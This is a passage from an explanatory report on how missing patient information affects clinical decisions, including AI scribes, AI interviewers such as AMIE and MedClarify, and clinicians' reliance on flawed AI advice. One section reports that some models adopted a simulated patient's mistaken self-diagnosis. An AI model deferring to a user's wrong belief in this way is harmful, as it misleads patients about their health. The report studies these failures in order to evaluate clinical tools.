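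The GPs often had good reason to leave information out. When they reviewed the tool's findings, they kept about half of the family cancer history but only 11% of the other family history. They kept 90% of the drug allergies, but the tool hadn't found significantly more of those than they had. A longer record isn't necessarily more useful, and a GP who has to sort through 1,683 items may overlook the few that matter.

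### Contextual errors

*Integrating Contextual Factors into Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Contextual Error*, by Saul Weiner, Alan Schwartz and colleagues, divides the task of accounting for a patient's circumstances into four steps. First the clinician notices a clue, called a contextual red flag, such as diabetes that has suddenly got worse. Then she asks the patient about it. If he replies that he has started working nights and now eats at different times, she has to recognise this as a contextual factor, meaning that it explains the problem. Lastly she changes the plan, here by fitting his insulin doses to his new hours. A clinician who skips a step will probably just raise the dose.

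To measure how often doctors complete all four steps, the group sent actors posing as patients to 111 internal medicine doctors, who didn't know which patients were actors. One actor played a man whose asthma had got worse. He gave a medical clue that could point to acid reflux and a contextual clue, saying that things had been tough since he lost his job. In some visits, a doctor who asked about the job would learn that he was using less of his expensive inhaler to make it last. In others, asking would reveal no such problem.

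The doctors asked about 51% of the contextual clues and 63% of the medical ones. Their plans were free of errors in 73% of visits with no complication, 38% with a medical complication, 22% with a contextual one and 9% with both. The researchers wrote only four cases, so the gap between 38% and 22% may partly reflect how hard they made each complication. Every visit also gave the doctor an opportunity to make a mistake, so these aren't the error rates of an ordinary clinic.

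Doctors asked the man with asthma about his circumstances in 80% of visits, but only 30% of visits ended with a suitable plan, such as a cheaper inhaler. In another case, a 73-year-old man was losing weight because he was homeless and didn't have enough food. Doctors who missed the clues typically ordered a CT scan, a colonoscopy and a chest X-ray to look for cancer.

A treatment plan, such as adding a third blood-pressure drug, can look reasonable on the chart and still be wrong for the patient. In *Uncharted territory*, Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues sent actors to doctors as patients and estimated that errors in their care cost about $174,000 over 399 visits. A reviewer who had only the medical records, and didn't know the correct diagnoses, could have identified $8,745 of that, or 5%. The other 95% came from care that looked appropriate given what the doctor had written down. Schwartz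 and Weiner declared that they own a consulting company that offers this kind of testing, so they have some interest in showing that chart review misses a lot. The 5% also depends on the four cases they chose. Still, the study is an unusually direct estimate of how little chart review can find when the chart leaves out the patient's circumstances.

The same problems occur with real patients. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013), patients at two US veterans' clinics carried hidden recorders into visits with 139 doctors in training, who had agreed to this in advance. In 601 recorded visits, the researchers found 548 contextual clues, and the doctors asked about 32% of them. A contextual factor emerged in 208 cases, sometimes because the patient volunteered it, and the doctor ignored it in 85. That is one known contextual error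 for every seven visits, and the true number is probably higher because nobody can count the factors that never came up.

High blood pressure was the clue in 54 cases. The doctors asked about it in 22, and a contextual factor emerged in 21. So the woman who couldn't afford her blood-pressure drug is not unusual.

When the doctor took the factor into account, the original problem later improved in 71% of cases, compared with 46% when the doctor didn't. But this was not an experiment, and doctors may find it easier to adapt a plan when the problem is easy to solve. Such problems would improve more often anyway.

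### A trial of prompts about context

The group first tried to reduce these errors by teaching. Workshops improved young doctors' performance with actors when the doctors knew they were being tested, but made no difference with real patients. Giving clinicians feedback on recordings of their own visits raised the share of contextual factors they addressed from 67% to 72%, but the feedback arrived weeks after each visit.

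Weiner and colleagues then built a decision-support tool to prompt doctors during the visit. Before the appointment, patients answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had difficulty taking their medicines as instructed, and picked reasons from a list. The software added clues from the record, including missed appointments and worsening blood pressure. The results appeared in a box in the doctor's note, and some of them triggered an alert. If the man with asthma had ticked "My medication is too expensive", an alert could have interrupted the doctor who tried to prescribe him a second inhaler.

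The researchers randomly assigned 452 patients of 39 clinicians at two Chicago medical centres to visits with or without the tool. All the patients filled in the questionnaire, but only the doctors in the tool group saw the answers.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor asked about the clue | 50% | 59% | 2.09 |
| Plan took the factor into account | 50% | 58% | 2.67 |
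| Problem improved within six months | 48% | 43% | 0.97 |

The tool led doctors to ask more questions and adapt more plans, but it didn't improve patients' health, the main outcome. Yet in both groups, problems improved more often when the doctor had adapted the plan.

The trial was too small to show whether the tool helped patients improve. The tool raised the share of adapted plans by 8 percentage points. If adapting a plan raises the chance of improvement by 25 points, as the difference between 71% and 46% suggests, the expected gain from the tool is 8% of 25, or 2 points. A trial of this size would almost certainly fail to detect that. The odds ratio of 0.97 is also hard to interpret, because the statistical model held constant whether the doctor had adapted the plan, and adapting plans was the main way the tool could help. But the unadjusted figures, 48% and 43%, show no sign of a benefit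 either.

Weiner and colleagues point out that adapted plans were followed by improvement more often in the group without the tool. Perhaps a doctor who discovers a problem by talking to the patient makes a better plan than one who responds to an alert. The association between adapted plans and better health could also be due to something else, such as differences in how capable patients are. In that case, better prompts wouldn't improve health even if they changed more plans.

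The trial shows that prompts can get a missing fact into a doctor's decision. This took human work as well as software, since 95% of the patients had help from a research assistant with the questionnaire.

### What a better-connected record could supply

The Dutch medication study gives a rough idea of how much linking different organisations' files would help. About a third of the discrepancies were drugs missing from either the GP's list or the pharmacist's, which a link between the two would mostly fix. Another third were drugs that only the patient mentioned, so neither list could have supplied them, though a hospital's list might have. The rest were differences in dose, and a link would reveal those but not show which dose the patient takes.

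Spain's prescribing record was national, but it didn't match what most patients took. *Using personal health records for medication continuity during transition of care* cites a Dutch study in which a national record of dispensed drugs captured 67% of patients' medicines. It missed mainly those sold without a prescription, which pharmacies can't report as dispensed prescriptions. Among patients who were prompted to update a record of their own, that record captured 82%. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so the gain from prompting is uncertain.

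A connected record can contain a clue about a patient's living circumstances, such as a missed refill, but rarely the explanation. In the Chicago trial, 11% of patients had contextual clues only in the record, 30% only in their questionnaire answers, and half in both.

| Type of information | What linked records could add | What someone has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Notes from other clinics | How they have changed since |
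| Medicines | Drugs prescribed or dispensed elsewhere | What the patient takes, including drugs bought without a prescription |
| Events elsewhere | Hospital letters, test results, vaccinations | Events that nobody recorded |
| Family history | What the patient told another doctor | Relatives' later illnesses |
| Living circumstances | Missed refills and appointments | The reason for them |
| Values | Wishes the patient expressed before | What the patient wants now, knowing the options |

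A doctor doesn't have to ask all of these questions. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, describe systems that collect symptoms and preferences directly from patients through apps and text messages. A form works as well as a doctor for finding out about cost, if its designers included the question. It works less well for values, because a patient may not know whether she wants an operation until someone has explained what recovery involves and answered her questions.

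Linking records also spreads their mistakes. One patient in Bell's survey had been sober for six years, but the record listed social drinking, and each new doctor who read it believed it. If more clinics could see that record, more doctors would start with the wrong information, and software that compared the clinics' copies would miss the error because the copies would match.

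## Why is this information hard to obtain, and do AI interviewers obtain more of it?

Information that a linked record can't supply has to come from the patient, usually through a conversation. The conversation can fail because the doctor doesn't ask, the patient forgets or would rather not say, or nobody records the answer in the note.

### Whether anyone asks

In 1984, Beckman and Frankel reported that doctors at one primary care practice interrupted their patients in 69% of visits, after 18 seconds on average. In *Eliciting the Patient’s Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues studied recordings of 112 later visits in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The clinicians asked what the patient wanted to discuss in only 36% of these visits (49% in primary care, 20% in specialist clinics). When they did ask, they interrupted the answer two-thirds of the time, after a median of 11 seconds, most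 often with a closed (yes-or-no) question.

Closed questions work badly for the woman who has stopped one of her two blood-pressure drugs. If her doctor asks "Are you taking your blood-pressure tablets?", she can truthfully say yes.

Uninterrupted patients took a median of only 6 seconds to finish. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) objected in a letter that this contradicts the paper's complaint about early interruption, because at least half of the patients should have finished before the doctor interrupted at 11 seconds. But the two figures describe different patients, since someone who says "I'm just here for my results" finishes before anyone can interrupt, while someone with a long story is still talking at 11 seconds. In older studies that Singh Ospina and colleagues cite, patients whose doctors let them talk took 92 seconds on average.

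Interrupting patients may matter less than failing to ask about their problems. Another cited study covered 70 visits, mostly with doctors in training. Afterwards, the doctors could identify 85% of patients' problems when they had let the patient finish speaking, 82% when they had interrupted and 59% when they had never asked. How pressed for time the doctors felt was not clearly related to whether they asked or interrupted.

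The 36% may be unusually low because the recordings came from trials of tools that help patients choose a treatment, so clinician and patient often knew in advance what the visit was about. But a doctor who starts a visit with a recommendation on her screen also has a topic already, and may see less reason to ask for another.

### What patients keep to themselves

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a health professional any of seven things. In an online sample with an average age of 36, 81% had done so. In a second sample, of people aged 50 and over, 61% had. Two of the seven items were diet and exercise, which about a fifth to a quarter of each sample had kept quiet about. The other five were:

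| What the patient avoided saying | Younger sample | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| Didn't understand the instructions | 32% | 24% |
| Wasn't taking a medicine as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| Was taking a certain medicine | 15% | 10% |
| Had taken someone else's prescription medicine | 14% | 9% |

When a patient disagrees with a recommendation but doesn't say so, her record can become inaccurate. She may politely accept a prescription for a drug she doesn't want and never collect it. Her record still lists the drug, so at her next visit the software counts it as a treatment that hasn't worked.

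The most common reason for keeping quiet was not wanting to be judged or lectured (82% in the younger sample and 64% in the older one). Many were embarrassed. Others didn't want to take up more of the clinician's time (45% and 36%), thought the fact didn't matter (39% and 33%), or didn't want it in their medical record (34% and 31%). A direct question would probably get the fact from a patient who thinks it doesn't matter, but a patient who fears a lecture can give a false answer. Levy and colleagues also cite a review of cancer patients' use of complementary medicine. Across studies, between 20% and 77% of patients hadn't told their doctors about it, and one common reason was that the doctors hadn't asked.

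These figures don't show how often a patient withholds something at any one visit. The survey asked about a lifetime of appointments, so one evasion about diet ten years ago counts the same as concealing a drug every month. AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show* reports the same objection from one commentator, Elstein. The figures could also be too low, because people who hide things from doctors may hide them from surveys too. Respondents in worse health were slightly more likely to have withheld something, but they have presumably also had more appointments.

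### Between the conversation and the note

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which is software that records the consultation and drafts the note. Scribes' notes can be more thorough than doctors' own. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments and rated the scribe's notes 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94 for the clinicians'. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 against 4.67). With only 18 pairs, neither difference is very reliable.

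But scribes also leave things out, as all six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* did at least once. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences from one scribe's summaries and found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and hallucinations, or made-up content, at a rate of 1.47%.

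A doctor who reads a draft note can see an invented symptom and delete it, but to spot an omission she has to remember what the patient said. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that she often reviews the draft after the patient has left, perhaps at the end of a day of similar consultations. A doctor who writes her own notes also relies on memory, but she starts from what she recalls. A doctor who starts from a fluent draft that is mostly right has less reason to search her memory for what is missing.

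A hospital could have a second LLM compare each note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that did this were good at checking what a note contained but close to chance at noticing what it lacked, even though the missing facts were in the transcript. The notes came from a companion audit, *One note in three* (2026), which tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Two of the three also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, because they rewrote the patient's history as something the doctor had observed. If a patient says on the phone that her ankles aren't swollen, and the note lists "no ankle swelling" under examination, the next reader will give it more weight than it deserves.

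Information can also be lost when the patient and doctor don't share a language. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on staged consultations in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes, ten in interpreting the patient's words and ten in interpreting the clinician's. One scribe's note included eight of the mistakes about the patient's words and three of those about the clinician's. The other's included ten and two. Fewer mistakes about the clinician's words reached the notes, probably because the recording also contained the clinician's own words in the language of the note. Mistakes about the patient's words matter most here, and the doctor can't catch them from memory because she heard only the interpreter's version.

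Patients forget things too. A man who takes nine medicines may know one of them only as the small white tablet, but a camera may help if he has the packets with him. The scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, omitting ten and recording 36 incorrectly. In one case, it recorded no known allergies for a patient with a prawn allergy.

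### How an AI interviewer chooses its questions

An AI interviewer doesn't have to move on to the next patient, so it can ask as many questions as the patient will answer. The information it obtains depends mostly on which questions it asks.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMIE, the system from which g-AMIE derives, gathers information from patients. AMIE maintains a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of gaps in the information, and a draft management plan. It writes each question to fill a gap that bears on the diagnoses, then revises all four in light of the answer. Before offering any assessment, it gives the patient its summary and invites corrections, which is useful because only the patient can tell that a fact about her is missing.

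MedClarify, the system that Wong and colleagues built, uses a formula to pick the question. It starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities of the possible diagnoses are:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

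Suppose a patient has four equally likely diagnoses, two involving the heart and two the stomach. The entropy is 2 bits. A question that separates heart from stomach leaves two diagnoses whatever the answer, so the entropy falls to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. A question that confirms or excludes one of the four identifies the diagnosis a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it leaves three diagnoses, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 1.19 bits, a gain of only 0.81 bits, so the system asks the first question.

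In MedClarify, an LLM proposes questions and the system simulates both a yes and a no answer to each. The system gives a bonus to questions that separate broad families of disease, and always includes a question about a disease not yet on the list of possible diagnoses. In one test case, a 50-year-old man had had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. An ordinary model asked him ten questions, mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

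Across several hundred cases with information removed, MedClarify was up to 27 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered without asking questions. Much of that gain may come from asking any questions at all, since the other model never got the extra facts.

The formula also assigns no value to questions that wouldn't change the diagnosis. Asking the woman who can't afford her drug about cost has an expected information gain of zero, so an interviewer designed only to narrow down the diagnosis would never ask. AMIE's draft plan gives it a reason to ask about treatment as well, but only if it treats her circumstances as missing information.

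Brodeur and colleagues found that the uncertainty in AMIE's working lists fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether or not its final list was right, so lower entropy does not mean that the interviewer is getting closer to the truth.

### What models lose when they have to ask

Early tests showed a large drop in accuracy when models had to obtain the facts themselves. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, by Johri, Jeong and colleagues, used 2,000 written cases. For each case, a second model played the patient and answered questions in everyday language. With four answers to choose from, GPT-4 was right in 82.0% of cases when it read the full text and in 62.7% when it had to interview the patient. Without the answer choices, those figures were 48.6% and 26.4%.

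The researchers then tested whether GPT-4 had failed to get the facts or had lost track of them in the dialogue. They rewrote each conversation as a single paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed, and asked GPT-4 again. It scored 66.9%, recovering about 4 of the 19 points it had lost. The other 15 seem to have been lost mostly because facts never came up. GPT-4's questions did help, because it scored only 52.0% when it had to answer from the patient's opening complaint alone. One of the smaller models did slightly worse after asking questions than before.

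These models are now several generations old. A later study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges*, compared two generations directly. It converted 815 difficult cases from a medical journal into conversations in which one simulated agent supplied the patient's history and another supplied examination findings and test results on request.

| Model | Full case | Conversation | Drop |
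|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23.2 points |
| o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 10.7 points |

The o1 model, which reasons at length before it replies, lost less than half as much accuracy as GPT-4o and generally needed fewer turns. But when it had to name the diagnosis without a list of options, it was right in only 31.7% of conversations.

Later studies have focused on how much of the history a model obtains, and their results vary widely. Claude Opus 5's 89.9% coverage of the necessary questions is at the high end. *Comparative Performance of agentic AI and Physicians in Taking Clinical History* (2026) tested software that checked each part of the history for completeness and kept asking questions until that part passed. With each of three different models, the software captured relevant facts with over 85% accuracy. None of the three is among the strongest models now available, so the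 checking routine may matter as much as the model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, 2026), a study from Kyoto, suggests the same. Six people without medical training acted out 66 cases for several versions of a chatbot built on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Doctors then checked each transcript against a list of facts in the case. With short instructions and no reasoning, the chatbot obtained 54% of the facts, hardly more than the 51% obtained by a commercial symptom checker with fixed multiple-choice questions. Adding either detailed instructions or reasoning raised this to about 60%, and adding both raised it to 72%.

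| Part of the history | Detailed instructions and reasoning | Detailed instructions only | Fixed multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 79% | 77% | 63% |
| Other symptoms | 80% | 76% | 65% |
| Past illnesses | 93% | 36% | 95% |
| Family history | 98% | 7% | 4% |
| Social history | 45% | 12% | 11% |

The two versions in the first columns had the same instructions to cover symptoms first, then past illnesses, then family history. The version without reasoning tended to stay on the symptoms. The test ended every conversation after 15 turns, a limit the chatbot could not detect in advance, so it missed the most information on the later topics.

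Even the best version collected social history poorly, because its instructions limited the topic to smoking and alcohol. Thawinwisan set this limit to keep the conversation from drifting. With such instructions, a chatbot might ask the man who was losing weight about smoking and drinking and miss that he was homeless. A doctor who skips the question about housing at one visit may ask it at the next, but if a developer leaves it out of the instructions, the chatbot may skip it with every patient.

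The actors answered whatever the chatbot asked, and said a fact was unknown if their script didn't include it. So the percentages measure how well the chatbot asks questions and don't reflect any of Levy and colleagues' findings about how patients answer.

### Patients who bring their own diagnosis

Some patients tell the interviewer a lot but fit it to their own theory of what is wrong. Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated such patients in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, using 1,273 exam questions. In one version the patient gave a balanced account, while in the other she believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. She still mentioned the contrary facts, so the right diagnosis was possible.

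GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8% when the patient had a mistaken theory, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as guessing among four answers. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, it picked the patient's theory 81% of the time. Warning the models about biased patients helped little. The reasoning model o1-mini's accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%, so newer reasoning models may well be less affected by patients' mistaken theories too.

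With balanced patients, these models scored at most 6 points lower in conversation than when they read the case, whereas GPT-4 lost 19 points in the test by Johri and colleagues. This is probably because the patients in Zuo and colleagues' simulation opened with a detailed account, including their history and findings, while GPT-4 had to draw most of the facts out. The main difficulty for models seems to be patients who don't volunteer what matters, rather than conversation itself.

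The researchers also had one model conduct the interview and o1-mini diagnose the patient from the transcript. This raised the score for the weakest interviewer, GPT-3.5, from 25.0% to 63.7%. With biased patients, o1-mini scored between 63.7% and 75.5% when other models conducted the interviews, and 85.1% when it conducted them itself. Since o1-mini made the diagnosis each time, at least 9 points depended on how the interview had gone. The other models' replies, which were part of the transcript, may have misled o1-mini, or those models may have failed to ask questions that would have exposed the patient's mistake.

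### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Tests with simulated patients can't show whether real patients will disclose embarrassing habits or manage to log in, so Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and then listed diagnoses they might want to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Google funded the study, and many of the researchers work there.

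The researchers accepted only patients who had a single complaint, spoke English as their main language and owned a computer. They excluded anyone who was pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in those months, and 114 patients started a conversation with AMIE. Twelve dropped out because of technical failures or departures from the protocol, and the researchers excluded another two partway through. The remaining 100 finished, and 98 of them then saw a doctor.

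For the two patients the researchers excluded, the reason for the visit in the chart wasn't what the patient really wanted to discuss. One conversation turned to a pregnancy and the other to mental health. A system that worked from the chart would have started with the wrong problem. AMIE's conversation brought out the right one, though a nurse's phone call might have done so too. Because both patients were excluded, the study's results on safety and accuracy don't show how AMIE handles such cases.

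A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to stop. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but doctors added something three times, once to check for symptoms of an emergency, once to explain when to seek urgent help, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, and the study's exclusions had removed many of the patients whose conversations were most likely to need stopping.

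Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included it for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 75% and at the top for 56%. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so their final diagnosis was usually the judgement of the treating doctor, who had been sent AMIE's list. Accuracy was slightly lower, though still high, for the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis.

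Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which were which. They rated the two similarly for diagnostic quality and for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but found the treating doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The treating doctors had the patient's record, a physical examination and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think this lack of context led AMIE to consider more possibilities and so propose more tests. The ratings fit earlier evidence that missing information about a patient's circumstances harms the plan more than the diagnosis.

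The evidence that AMIE obtained more information than usual is weaker. Doctors said in interviews that its summaries often had more detail than standard intake notes, and that they could spend the visit checking facts instead of gathering them. The doctors who rated the transcripts found few gaps: an inadequate family history in four cases, past medical history in two and medication history in one. But they could see only what AMIE had asked and what the patient had replied, so a transcript would have looked complete even if the patient had left out a drug. The study also had no comparison group, so it didn't measure how many facts a doctor or nurse would have obtained from the same patients.

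Doctors sometimes saw patients without having read the information AMIE obtained. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), treating doctors reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or the summary before the visit. Doctors returned no survey for the other 38 visits, so the true share could be higher or lower. Staff had to email each transcript because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records, and connecting it would probably help. Some doctors also disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice.

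### Whether people tell a machine more

A machine might still obtain facts that a doctor wouldn't, if patients find it easier to confide in. AJMC reported that Elstein, who commented on the survey of non-disclosure, suggested an "impersonal survey instrument" for this purpose. The idea is reasonable because fear of being judged was the most common reason for keeping quiet. The Chicago trial of prompts about context gives it some indirect support, since its questionnaire brought out clues that weren't in the patients' records. But research assistants helped patients answer it, and nobody tested whether the patients would have told a doctor the same things.

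Patients' other reasons for withholding information apply at least as much to machines. About a third of the time, respondents to the survey said they hadn't wanted a fact in their medical record. A chatbot that sends its transcript to the doctor puts everything in that record. Preston and colleagues warn that patients may also be less willing to talk to a clinician about matters such as drug use if an AI scribe is recording. This could offset the gain from capturing more of what patients say.

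In Boston, fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, although most would have been happy to use it again. They also knew that a doctor was watching, so we can learn little from their answers about what they would type if nobody were watching. A patient who had been skipping her tablets because of the cost, for example, would have had much the same reasons to hide it as in a consulting room.

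## Do clinicians notice when a recommendation is wrong?

Some recommendations will be wrong even when the interview they are based on goes well, and the clinician has to catch them. To measure how often clinicians do, researchers give them cases with advice, some of it wrong, and compare their decisions with the right answers. Many of these experiments have alarming results, but how alarming depends on what the same clinicians would have decided without the advice, which some of the experiments didn't measure.

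### Two rates

Advice can correct a clinician's decision only when she would otherwise be wrong and the advice is right, and it can make her decision wrong only when the reverse is true. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a framework by Schemmer and colleagues to measure a separate rate for each situation.

The adoption rate (technically, relative AI reliance) is how often clinicians switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the advice is right. The resistance rate (relative self-reliance) is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. A clinician who follows all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and one who ignores all advice has the reverse. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

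Average accuracy can rise even if the resistance rate is poor. In this invented example, a doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients, first alone and then with a tool's advice:

| | Patients | Right alone | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and tool both right | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 160 | 0 | 120 |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Doctor and tool both wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |
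| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 875 |

Her accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, so the tool would look like a success in a trial that measured only accuracy. Her adoption rate is 75% (120 of 160). But of the 60 patients she was right about and the tool was wrong about, she gave up her right answer for 45, so her resistance rate is only 25%. Her accuracy still rises because the tool had more opportunities to help her (160) than to mislead her (60).

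That balance can change even if she behaves as before. Suppose she moves to a clinic with thinner records, where she is still right about 800 patients in 1,000 but the tool is right about only 700. The tool might now be right about 60 of the patients she would get wrong, and wrong about 160 of those she would get right. With the same two rates, she gains 45 right answers and loses 120, so her accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%.

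Neither rate covers patients for whom the doctor and the tool are both wrong. The woman who couldn't afford one of her blood-pressure drugs is in this group if her doctor decides from the chart alone, because the doctor would have added a third drug even without the software's recommendation. Other errors caused by missing information will often fall into this group too.

### Experiments with planted errors

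The simplest way for researchers to get enough wrong advice for an experiment is to write it themselves. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference sources.

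Half of the doctors got ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of them. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

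Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

The loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably greater than 14 points. Three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups, so if the average covers all six, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. Many doctors also never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

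But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without any. If these doctors would have scored 79% on their own, the good advice raised one group's score by about 6 points and the errors lowered the other's by about 6. If they would have scored 85%, the errors caused the whole difference between the groups. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities. It also can't be used to calculate a resistance rate, because it doesn't show which doctors would have been right without ChatGPT.

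Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a much larger difference. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

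| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists didn't follow the suggestions blindly. Even when a suggestion was right, they gave a different, wrong rating about a fifth of the time. But nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the benefit of right suggestions and how much from the harm of wrong ones. If a radiologist would have rated 60% correctly on her own, wrong suggestions reduced her accuracy by less than the table seems to show.

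Radiologists may also search an image less carefully after a tool has marked it clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The eye-tracking results are more direct evidence of reduced scrutiny than a wrong final answer, because careful readers also make mistakes.

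Written advice produced similar results. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them before sending. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

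In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts that contained four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, a fifth or more must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of review would have counted these doctors as having checked the message. Biro and colleagues didn't ask any doctors to answer the same messages without a draft, so it's unclear how many would have missed the blood clot on their own, though probably few would have misspelled the drug.

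These were all reasoning errors. The messages contained signs of the clot and the child's illness, and a doctor could check the drug's name and the vaccine guidance without asking the patient.

Clinicians sometimes accept advice that they trust less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported trusting incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists often put a breast image in the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

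### Misinformation or deference to machines

Qazi and colleagues attribute their result to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows the ordinary effect of misinformation and isn't evidence of special deference to machines. A doctor might do just as badly after reading the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter.

The trial can't test this objection, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from software and others that it came from a colleague. If both groups followed it equally often, misinformation would be enough to explain the result. If doctors followed it more often when they thought it came from software, that would be evidence of deference to machines. A third group, given no advice, would show how much harm the advice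 did in each case.

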